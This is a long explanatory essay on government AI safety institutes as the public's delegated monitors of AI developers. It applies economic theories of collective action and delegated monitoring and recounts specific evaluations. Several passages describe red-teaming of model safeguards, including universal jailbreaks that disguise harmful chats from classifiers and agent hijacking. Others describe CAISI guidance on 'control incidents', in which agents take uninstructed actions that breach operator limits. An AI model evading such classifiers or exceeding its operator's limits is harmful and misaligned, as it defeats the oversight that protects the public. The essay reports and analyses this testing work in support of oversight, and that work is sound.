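# Government AI safety institutes as the public's monitor of AI developers

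## Why citizens rely on a public institute to watch AI developers

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and reports on what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments, including those of Canada and Japan, have since set up their own. Most of the testing concerns the few developers that train the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

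Nearly everyone has some stake in what AI developers do. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network harms patients who have never used an AI model. But these patients are among millions of dispersed citizens who each have a small stake and almost no individual influence, and who have no obvious way to find out beforehand whether a model could help with such an attack.

### The price of paying attention

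Developers often publish a safety report with a new model. Suppose that reading one closely takes ten hours, that a single reader has a one in ten million chance of changing the outcome (by alerting a member of parliament, say, or a newspaper), and that the better outcome is worth £100,000 to that reader. The expected gain from reading is the chance multiplied by the value:

£100,000 × 1/10,000,000 = £0.01

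The expected gain from ten hours of reading is therefore one penny. If the reader's time is worth £10 an hour, the reading costs £100, ten thousand times the expected gain. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true chance, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the reader were a thousand times more influential, the expected gain would be £10, still a tenth of the cost. Staying uninformed for this reason is called rational apathy. The citizen in the example does care about the outcome, valuing the better one at £100,000, but is still better off not reading the report.

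If ten million people have the same stake, one person's ten hours of reading are worth a penny to each of them and £100,000 to all of them together. As a group, they should want somebody to do the reading. But each person gets the penny whether or not they do it, so each does best to leave the work to others. This is called free riding, and the economist Mancur Olson built his theory of groups on the question of when any single member gains enough to do the work for everyone.

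People are less selfish than this arithmetic assumes. A reader who values strangers' gains as much as her own arrives at the £100,000 figure and reads the report. Some academics, journalists and charity workers already do something like that. But they mostly work from what the developer has chosen to publish, and their donors are also tempted to let others give.

Markets do not provide enough protection from dangerous AI either, because that protection is a public good. One person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can withhold it from people who haven't paid. If a tester finds a way to get a model to help make a pathogen and the developer blocks it, the fix protects everyone who might have caught the disease, so no company can sell it to one household and exclude the next. Companies can sell other kinds of AI safety. A hospital, for example, can pay a firm to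 check a diagnostic tool and keep the benefit for itself. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the cluster of think tanks and testing firms that has grown up around the UK institute with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. But buyers in that market pay for their own protection, so donations or taxes have to fund protection for the wider public.

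Citizens can learn only so much by reading, because they cannot run the most informative tests themselves. Those tests need specialists, computing power and a version of the model that the public cannot get. This is the argument for a delegated monitor, a body that watches on behalf of many people so that each of them need not. The economist Douglas Diamond worked out when such an arrangement is worth its cost for banks. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the UK's minister for AI, offered a precedent. Parliament's early laws protecting children in mills achieved little, he recalled, because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The parallel supports the need for expertise but is weaker on powers, since the 1833 Act gave inspectors a right to enter the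 mills and the UK's AI institute has no equivalent right.

### The institutes

The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce formed in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, arguing that AI companies should not mark their own homework. It was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US institute, also announced in November 2023, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in October 2026 it took a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence".

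Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese bodies as a single model, a technical arm of government that deals only with the safety of advanced AI and has no regulatory powers.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of institutes. Australia, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, France, Italy and Germany joined the three countries that already had one. Kenya, the only African member, has also joined. Several governments signed up before they had an institute. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024, France created one in January 2025, and Australia announced its own in November 2025. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre. India, which did not sign in Seoul, announced an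 institute in January 2025. The EU is represented by the European Commission's AI Office, which regulates AI as well as testing it. In China, as of late 2024, Araujo and colleagues found an "AI Safety Network" of research organisations with little government involvement. The international network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates it, and it met in Seoul again in July 2026.

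The institutes' core work is testing, but they also publish research, fund projects and advise companies. The AI Security Institute's blog posts for 2026 cover a study of whether chatbots admit to being machines when users ask, an assessment with CAISI of the cyber skills of the model Kimi K3, and a first round of grants for 60 research projects. The institute also gives away Inspect, its testing software, which several other national institutes use. Pairs of institutes also cooperate alongside the network. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments agreed to share information on risks and to explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. In the same month, CAISI released guidance for companies, written with two US security agencies, on AI agents that act outside their instructions.

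### One evaluation, from agreement to report

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test of two OpenAI models. The test is a good example of the sequence, although the early stages of any evaluation happen in private, so some of the detail comes from AISI's general account of its methods.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaboration, and no British law obliges either company to take part. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI does much of its evaluation on models it receives before launch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off for the cybersecurity test. The version ordinary users get should refuse to attack a network, but evaluators want to know what the model could do if somebody got round the refusal.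 Their scores therefore measure capability and are little guide to how the public version behaves.

How long the testing lasts depends on what turns up. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post of October 2024, staff described three tiers:

- **Light:** automated tests across many areas, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report.
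- **Standard:** one to two weeks of partly manual work when the automated results suggest a real increase in a worrying ability. Testers build tools around the model and devise new attacks on its safeguards.
- **Elevated:** several weeks, for a large jump or an alarming result. Specialists probe the model at length, and there may be trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, for instance, a search engine.

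AISI called this a pilot and an ideal, so actual evaluations may be less orderly.

The December test used a simulated company network, "Zero Energy", that took five months to build. Earlier simulations had a deliberately planted way in, but this one had none that its designers knew of. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

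Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but not whether they would have gained one on their own. The network also had no human defenders. Both conditions made the test easier. AISI still called its results a lower bound on the models' abilities, because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before and it suspects they can do more.

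Institutes normally give a developer private feedback before it releases a model. Testers report which attacks got past the safeguards so that the developer can strengthen them. Much of an institute's direct effect on safety probably happens at this stage, where citizens cannot see it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The reported cases include several serious ones that could have helped someone make biological weapons, which the developer fixed before launch.

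The last step is a published report, though not every evaluation gets one. In this case, the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, responded to the report by advising organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as obsolete.

No step in the sequence is a licence. AISI can neither approve a release nor block one, and it wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) draws a contrast with cars, which a US federal agency crashes into walls before sharing the data with the public and setting safety standards that manufacturers must meet. AISI and CAISI test models, but neither can set standards that developers must meet. AISI publishes some of its results, while CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according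 to the same article.

### The chain from citizen to machine

Economists describe arrangements like this one as relationships between a principal and an agent, who does a task for the principal and may have his own aims. Four such relationships, or things that resemble them, link a citizen to an AI model, and they rest on different kinds of authority.

| Link | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
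|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens over government | Law: elections, Parliament | Law: elections, Congress | Law, less directly: national governments and the European Parliament choose the Commission |
| Government over institute | Law: AISI is part of the prime minister's own office | Law: CAISI is part of the Commerce Department | Law: the AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Institute over developer | Consent | Consent | Law: can demand information, run evaluations and seek fines |
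| Developer over AI system | Technical control | Technical control | Technical control |

Governments can easily direct their institutes. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed the AI Security Institute (AISI) and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that on 30 November he asked AISI to publish, that same afternoon, a letter briefing him on the growing risks, and that he quoted its conclusions to a committee of MPs. The prime minister therefore chose when citizens learned what the institute thought. This fits AISI's stated mission, which is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Under that mission, the institute serves the government directly and citizens only through the government.

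The British and American institutes depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri no longer think it can take companies' goodwill for granted after a 17-day interruption in the autumn of 2026. Burnham's announcement also relied on goodwill, asking the companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. In the United States, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes two voluntary federal arrangements, a June 2026 scheme for government scrutiny of models before release and a one-page accord that six companies signed in September. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers under the AI Act. It can require documents from developers that sell in the European market, evaluate their models itself and demand changes, with fines of up to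 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

OpenAI and Anthropic build models for their customers and investors, so calling them agents of the institute would be misleading. An employer can fire an agent who hides things, but no institute hired these companies. A tester who depends on a company's consent also has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it.

Developers control their AI systems through engineering, which can fail. Guidance from CAISI and its partner agencies, summarised in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. In an ordinary cyber incident, by contrast, the system is attacked. AISI wrote in a letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that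 current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The American guidance, which companies are free to ignore, advises them to design their controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them.

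## When delegated monitoring pays, and whether a state institute fits

Citizens who rely on an institute to monitor AI developers save themselves the effort, but they have to trust the institute. Olson's theory of groups explains why it usually takes a state to set up such a body. Diamond's theory of banks gives a way to judge whether the drawbacks of trusting it outweigh the effort saved.

### Olson's three kinds of group

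In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued against the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it. He begins with a competitive industry, where the firms could all get a higher price by producing less. But each firm is too small to move the price alone, so each keeps producing and hopes the others will cut back, and the price falls for them all. Members of a trade union or a lobby face the same choice when asked for dues, as do the residents of a country that wants protection from dangerous AI.

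What matters is how much of the benefit goes to any single member. Suppose that a shared good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and that one member gets a fraction F of that value. This member gains by paying for everything alone if

F × V > C

Suppose the shared good is AISI, the UK's institute, and that it costs £70 million a year, a round figure of about the right size. Nobody knows the true value of its work, but suppose it is worth £700 million a year to the UK's roughly 70 million residents, or £10 each. A resident would want to fund the institute alone only if they received more than a tenth of the national benefit, and an equal share is one seventy-millionth.

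In what Olson calls a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from a collective good to pay for it alone. The owner of a large estate might save so much from a property tax cut that he would fund the whole campaign for it, and the owners of small cottages would get their tax cuts free. Nobody in an intermediate group gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them stops contributing, and they may or may not reach a deal. A latent group is so large that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so its members have no reason to contribute, however much they would all gain. The dispersed citizens who would benefit from safer AI form a latent group.

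A latent group acts only if somebody rewards or punishes each member for their own behaviour. Olson calls this reward or punishment a selective incentive. An association might offer cheap insurance to members who pay their dues, while a state punishes people who don't pay their taxes. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through donations, even though states can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture.

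Olson's theory is weakest on altruism. He thought it could be extended to charities and religious bodies but was not particularly useful for studying them, and some of the people who scrutinise AI developers work for charities. Donors who care about strangers may well pay for some monitoring, but it would be surprising if they paid for enough, since no state has been able to fund its army or courts through donations.

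### Whether the state is the member who pays

Within a single country, the state is the means by which residents make each other pay for testing, which is Olson's remedy for a latent group. In Britain, that means 70 million residents paying about £1 each a year. Calling the state the privileged member of the group is misleading, because a privileged member has enough at stake to pay for testing on everyone's behalf, as a very large resident who got a tenth of the benefit might.

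Taxes pay for the institute but don't give anyone a reason to check its work, so rational apathy about developers becomes rational apathy about the institute. A resident has as little to gain from studying AISI's work as from studying a developer's safety report. Olson noticed the same problem in large meetings, where everyone wants a sound decision but few people study the issues, because one person's preparation hardly affects the outcome.

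Ministers are a partial exception. A prime minister whom voters would blame for an AI disaster has a much larger stake in the institute's work than any one voter. But that stake is staying in office, and a minister can sometimes do that by managing news coverage instead of reducing the danger.

The idea of a privileged member fits better between countries, because no world government can tax them all. One large country might gain enough from safer models to test them itself, which would also protect people abroad. Olson's analysis of small groups gives two predictions for this case.

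One problem is that the large country would test too little. It would keep spending only until another dollar of testing brought it a dollar of benefit, ignoring what other countries gain. If benefits were proportional to the size of each economy, the United States would get about a quarter of them and the UK about 3%. The United States would then stop when an extra dollar of testing was still worth about $4 to the world, and the UK, acting alone, would stop when it was still worth about $33.

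Olson's theory also predicts that small countries would leave the testing to the large one, since they benefit from it without paying. He called this a tendency for the small to exploit the great. In 1966 he and the economist Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to military alliances and found that NATO's larger members spent a larger share of their income on defence.

The AI institutes fit the second prediction poorly. Britain has a much smaller economy than the United States, yet it announced an institute at the same time, coordinates the international network, and publishes tests of American models. Perhaps British ministers think the danger is greater. Another explanation is that a country with an institute gets some benefits it need not share: its government hears about dangerous abilities early, its officials get a say in international talks, and its testing firms grow. These benefits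 work like selective incentives and could explain why a middling power pays for something it might have had free. They also give its government a reason to keep some findings secret. It can easily do this with weaknesses that developers have not fixed, although fixing them would help everyone.

The network, with around a dozen members, looks like an intermediate group, in which each government can notice whether another is doing its share. Olson adds that a group can make contributions easier to notice by publicising them. He also warns that even a privileged group can fail to act if each member that could provide the good alone waits for another to do so.

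### Diamond's bank

Olson explains how the money gets raised. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, studied what happens once a delegate has the money. He asked why savers lend to firms through banks instead of directly. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, worked through a simpler version with numbers.

A firm needs $1 million for a project, and 10,000 savers have $100 each. The project has an 80% chance of returning $1.4 million and a 20% chance of returning $1 million, and only the firm's owner will see which. The savers want an average return of 5%. If they ask for a share of the profits, the owner will report that there were none and keep the money.

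They can do better with a debt contract. The owner promises a fixed sum, and if he pays any less the savers shut the firm down, which in this model leaves everyone with nothing. He can pay the fixed sum only when the project goes well, so for the savers to get $1.05 million on average, the sum f has to satisfy

0.8 × f = $1.05 million

This gives f = $1.3125 million, an interest rate of 31.25%. The contract works but is wasteful. When the project returns only $1 million, the savers destroy a business worth $1 million because they cannot tell whether the owner is unable or unwilling to pay. The expected waste is 20% of $1 million, or $200,000.

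Somebody who could see the firm's accounts would accept $1 million when that was all there was, and would insist on full payment otherwise. Monitoring the firm costs $200. If one person does it for everybody, $200 saves $200,000. If each of the 10,000 savers does it, they spend $2 million on watching a $1 million loan. So they should pick one monitor, who then knows things that they don't. The savers cannot even tell whether the monitor bothered to look. Diamond calls the cost of dealing with this the delegation cost, and concludes that delegated monitoring pays when

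K + D ≤ min[S, m × K]

Here K is the cost of monitoring once, D is the delegation cost, m is the number of people the monitor acts for, and S is what monitoring saves. The right side is the smaller of S and m × K, so hiring a monitor has to be cheaper than having everyone monitor and cheaper than having no monitoring.

### The sum for the United Kingdom

The assumed figures for AISI give K = £70 million and m = 70 million. If every resident ran an institute of their own, the total cost would be

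m × K = 70 million × £70 million = £4.9 quadrillion

This is well over a thousand times what the British economy produces in a year. It is fairer to compare AISI with residents who each spend £100 worth of time reading a safety report, as in the earlier example. Their reading would cost £7 billion in total, a hundred times as much as AISI, and they would learn less. Delegated monitoring therefore costs less than direct monitoring unless D is almost £7 billion a year.

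The harder test is to compare the institute with having no monitor at all. If good monitoring saves £700 million a year, the institute is worth having as long as D stays below £630 million. In Diamond's model of a bank, D is the cost of keeping the banker honest. Nobody has designed a contract that keeps an AI institute honest, so the main part of D for AISI is probably the harm that results when it misses problems or plays them down.

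Suppose that AISI misses or hides a fraction x of the findings that would have prevented harm, and residents lose that fraction of the £700 million. The institute still pays for itself as long as

£70 million + x × £700 million < £700 million

This holds until x reaches 90%, so even a fairly poor institute would be worth its budget if its failures only left people uninformed. False reassurance is worse, because hospitals and banks that trust a clean report may drop their own precautions. If the resulting harm is £1 billion multiplied by x, the institute stops being worth its budget once x passes about 37%.

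These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how strong the cost argument for delegating is. Arguing about the size of an institute's budget therefore settles little. A critic needs to show that the institute is unfaithful to the public, and ideally also that people rely on it more than they should.

### Why depositors can trust a bank

Diamond's savers seem to have the same problem, since they can't see what the banker is doing. In his solution, they treat the banker as they treated the firm's owner. The bank promises them a fixed sum, and they shut it down if it pays less.

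Delegating monitoring to a bank achieves nothing if the bank makes only one loan. The bank has to promise its depositors more than $1 million for them to average a 5% return. Whenever the firm returns only $1 million, the bank can't keep that promise and the depositors close it, so they close the bank as often as they would have closed the firm.

A bank with two independent loans does better. If only one project goes badly, the income from the other covers the shortfall, so the depositors shut the bank only when both do, which happens 4% of the time (20% × 20%). The firms can then borrow at 18.875% instead of 31.25%. The banker keeps what is left after repaying the depositors, and good monitoring increases that amount, so the banker has a reason to monitor.

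The delegation cost consists of that remainder and the expected loss when the bank fails. The remainder averages about $61,000 per loan, far more than the $200 of work involved, but the banker would not do the work without the prospect of it. Diamond puts the total, D, at $140,800 per loan, which counts the full loss from the failure of a two-loan bank against each loan. Splitting that loss between the two loans lowers D to about $100,800. Either figure is well below the $200,000 that monitoring saves.

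As the number of independent loans grows, bad luck averages out. An honest bank almost never fails, so the banker needs less and less reward and D approaches zero. The rate that firms pay falls to about 6.3%, barely more than is needed to cover the savers' 5% return, the cost of monitoring and the risk of a bad project. Diamond concedes that this result is idealized, because real loans tend to go bad together and no bank has infinitely many of them.

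Bank depositors have two advantages over citizens. They know what the bank owes them and can see whether it pays, without knowing anything about its loans. And because the bank has many loans, its failure to pay depositors is strong evidence of bad banking.

Citizens have nothing like the repayment to judge AISI by, because usually no disaster happens whether it does its job well or badly. Suppose that the yearly chance of a serious AI disaster is 2% with a faithful institute and 4% with a lax one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 82% with the faithful institute and 66% with the lax one. A citizen who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would, after ten such years, put the probability that the institute was faithful at only 55%.

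An institute also gains little from averaging across developers, because the three main developers' models are probably more alike than the borrowers of a well-run bank. If testers miss a dangerous ability in one company's model, they may well miss it in the others, since they use the same tests. Several national institutes share testing software, so a fault in it could mislead them all.

An institute doesn't face the bank's penalty either. Depositors shut a bank if and only if it fails to pay, but a government can cut an institute's budget or change its mission at any time, for reasons unrelated to whether it was faithful. The threat therefore gives staff no particular reason to be honest with citizens, and they may learn to avoid annoying ministers instead. Diamond advises bankers to shed risks that they can't influence by monitoring, such as changes in general interest rates, but an institute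 can't shed the risk of an election.

An institute can partly make up for this by making commitments that outsiders can check. AISI did something like this when it published a result from the Zero Energy test that contradicted its own forecast. A record of public predictions, right and wrong, gives citizens a check a little like a loan's repayment date, though it shows more about the institute's judgement than about what it has left out.

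### Paying the monitor

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had asked the general question of who monitors the monitor in 1972. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, the weight they load doesn't reveal which of them was slacking, so it is worth having someone watch them. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the watcher keep whatever the team earns after everyone else is paid, so that she would lose money by slacking herself. Diamond's banker has a similar arrangement and keeps what is left after the depositors are paid.

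It is hard to see how a government could copy this for AI. Safer models are a public good, so nobody can collect what they are worth and give the surplus to AISI's staff. The same problem makes a public monitor necessary and rules out the simplest way of keeping it honest. A government could pay testers for each flaw they found, but that would give them a reason to look for flaws that were easy to find and count.

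Reputation may help keep AISI's staff honest. Diamond's 1984 model allowed for penalties other than lost money, and a scientist suffers one when colleagues catch her skewing a result. This only works if colleagues outside the institute can repeat the test, and for an unreleased model they usually can't. Much of what makes a job at AISI attractive, such as early access to the newest models, also comes from the developers, so the institute and the developers might collude. Parliamentary committees, public auditors and other countries' institutes can monitor AISI too, but they also need monitoring.

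### Audits and villagers in Java

Theory gives reasons to doubt a state monitor but doesn't establish that citizens would do better. Olken (2005), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared state and citizen monitoring in a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800. Village officials could steal by claiming for more rock, sand and labour than they used.

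Before work began, officials in some randomly chosen villages learned that the government's audit agency would definitely examine their road project, rather than with the usual chance of about 4%. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read out their findings at an open village meeting. In a separate part of the experiment, some villages received 300 or 500 written invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, which residents could put in sealed boxes.

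To find out how much money had gone missing, Olken sent engineers who had nothing to do with the audits. They dug ten holes in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel, while surveyors checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Some material always gets lost in construction, so his team also built four short test roads to measure the loss. He measured theft as the difference between what a village claimed to have spent and what its road should have cost.

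About 28% of the money went missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, and audits cut that by about 8 percentage points. The estimate is not very precise. It fell to 4.8 points with one method, and if audits had no effect, there would still be a 3% to 6% chance of a difference as large as the main estimates. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected, since villages they visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

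The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers filled in some 140 comment forms per meeting. Participants in the villages with invitations were more likely to bring up corruption. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

Olson's theory explains this rather well. If 28% of $8,800 disappears in a village of 2,500 adults, each adult loses about a dollar's worth of road and can expect to share in any recovery whether or not they attend the meeting. A worker whose wages go missing loses his own money. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. Better information can't explain the difference, because Olken found that villagers knew less about the missing wages than about the missing materials.

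Citizens' monitoring is easier to weaken when it passes through the people being monitored. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, adds in its summary of the experiment that the comment forms had an effect only when schools handed them out, bypassing local officials.

The experiment is good evidence that an outside official can monitor better than scattered citizens, even in a country where the auditors might have been corrupt. It is weaker evidence for an institute like AISI. The Indonesian auditors could enter any village on their list, and village officials couldn't refuse them entry or decide what they saw. Rock and gravel are also easier to measure than a model's ability to attack a computer network. Olken could tell whether the audits worked only because he had a separate measure of theft, and nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous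 an AI model is.

The audits also relied on voters, who did much of the punishing based on information from the state. The auditors' findings could have led to prosecution, but this was rare, and officials had more reason to fear public embarrassment, having to return the money, or losing office. In villages where the head faced an election within two years, audits cut missing spending by about 31 percentage points.

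Officials also adapted to the audits. In audited villages, their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely, when the average chance was about 30%. Olken thinks officials were probably hiring relatives as a substitute for stealing, since the auditors didn't check who had been hired, though he can't rule out that the relatives worked harder. A developer that knows which abilities an institute tests could likewise concentrate on those and neglect the rest.

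### Four conditions for a faithful delegate

Diamond's banker and the Javanese auditors share four features, and citizens can rely on an AI safety institute only if it has all four.

A monitor needs access to what it monitors. The banker can read the firm's accounts and the auditors can inspect the road, but AISI sees only the models and versions that developers agree to show it.

A monitor must be able to interpret what it observes. Diamond assumes that a lender must learn the borrower's business before the loan falls due, because an outsider can't make much sense of the figures. Similarly, an institute needs staff who know enough about models to tell a harmless result from a worrying one, and tests that measure what they are meant to.

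A delegated monitor has to report truthfully to its principals. The auditors read their findings to the village. If an institute reports only to ministers, citizens depend on them to pass on its findings.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on the monitor's report. Depositors can close a bank, and villagers can vote out a village head. AISI cannot stop a release, so its findings matter only if a developer, a government or the public acts on them.

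Strength in one condition does little to make up for weakness in another. If each of the four conditions independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be 41%. If the other three conditions were certain to hold but nobody could act on the institute's findings, it would be useless as a monitor, however good its tests.

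## The view that an institute working by agreement is the best monitor available

Many supporters of the British and American institutes see the reliance on voluntary agreements as a strength. They argue that developers show more to testers who cannot punish them, which lets the testers find more faults. The developer then fixes those faults, ideally before release. If developers stop cooperating, the government can still pass a law.

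### Testers without the power to punish

The British government separated testing from regulation from the start. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers promised Parliament an institute that was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. They hoped it could act as a "trusted intermediary". Developers had no clear way to tell the government what they knew about their models, while competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. A body that every developer trusted could collect knowledge from all of them.

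The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly warns that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. The think tank also wanted a narrow law on the safety of the most advanced models, so it saw no conflict between regulating developers and keeping AISI out of the regulator's role.

A developer's incentives explain why the separation might matter. Suppose that giving testers extra help, such as engineers' time and internal documents, costs a developer £1 million and raises the chance of finding a serious fault before release from 30% to 60%. Finding the fault early saves the developer £10 million in repairs and lost customers. The extra help is then worth

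(60% − 30%) × £10 million = £3 million

and the developer provides it. Now suppose that the testers can fine the developer £8 million for any serious fault they find. Each discovery is worth only £2 million to the developer, so the extra help is worth

(60% − 30%) × £2 million = £0.6 million

which is less than it costs. A law could still force the developer to hand over the model, but it would be much harder to force its engineers to be helpful.

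The result reverses if the fine is for faults that emerge after release. Finding a fault early then saves the developer £18 million, the extra help is worth £5.4 million, and the threat of a fine makes cooperation more attractive. The incentive argument is therefore a reason not to punish developers for faults found in testing, but it doesn't justify leaving them unregulated.

There is less evidence for this step than for the others. The regulatory news service MLex reported that Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, told a standards summit that companies submitted their models because they wanted somebody to point out the problems. In an early statement of the trade-off, Araujo and colleagues said that the institutes' close relationship with industry was productive but might threaten their impartiality. The EU offers a better test, because its AI Office deals with the same developers and can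 seek fines against them. If developers gave AISI internal documents that they withheld from the AI Office for as long as they could, that would be good evidence that enforcement powers make them guarded. Without such a comparison, the claim rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on testimony like Ilott's.

### What closer access adds

The second step has better support, and Anthropic has explained how it works. The company gave AISI and CAISI early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company also gave them models with no, some and full protection, design documents, a record of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as the testers worked.

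With these, a tester can develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. The scores help because they show how close a failed attack came. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all, but someone who learns which dials are right needs at most 40 tries. Classifier scores are less informative, but they speed up the search for the same reason.

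The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits this kind of access, including tools and safeguard details that the public cannot see, for the success of the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that outside evaluators will need still more access as models become more sophisticated. If so, developers' goodwill will become more valuable.

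Closer access also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages, so some of the faults AISI found would have been much harder for a criminal to find. A count of faults therefore overstates the danger that testing removed, at least until attackers can find the same faults as easily.

### What the institutes found and what developers changed

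OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two joint projects in some detail. The first concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on its user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. The team found two new weaknesses that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on other websites.

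CAISI's team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. The team then combined the weaknesses with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of hearing about them. The product was already on sale, so the fix came after release, but it fits a looser promise that Narayan made in December 2025, when CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* quoted him on fixing vulnerabilities "before they are widely used".

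In the second project, AISI tested the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. Testing ran from May 2025 until OpenAI released the products in July and August. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. It also turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again.

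AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or to further training for the classifiers. OpenAI says AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, testers could still find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on almost any harmful request), but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would therefore probably notice and ban an attacker before the attack was ready. This protection depends on OpenAI continuing to watch for those warnings and act on them.

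Some supporters claim more than OpenAI does. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, says that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. OpenAI wrote only that it had triaged the reports (sorted them by urgency) and that some of them led to changes of various kinds. It did not say that every report led to a fix, or give dates. Granados Hernández was also a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google is one of the companies AISI tests.

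Government testers attacked the safeguards on Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found weaknesses before and after release. One attack, a universal jailbreak, disguised harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that one.

The evidence for CAISI's other work is much thinner. On 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is good evidence that developers will cooperate on a large scale without a legal duty. But CAISI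 named no models or results and described none of the "voluntary product improvements" it mentioned, so the number of evaluations shows how much testing it did but not how much that testing improved the products.

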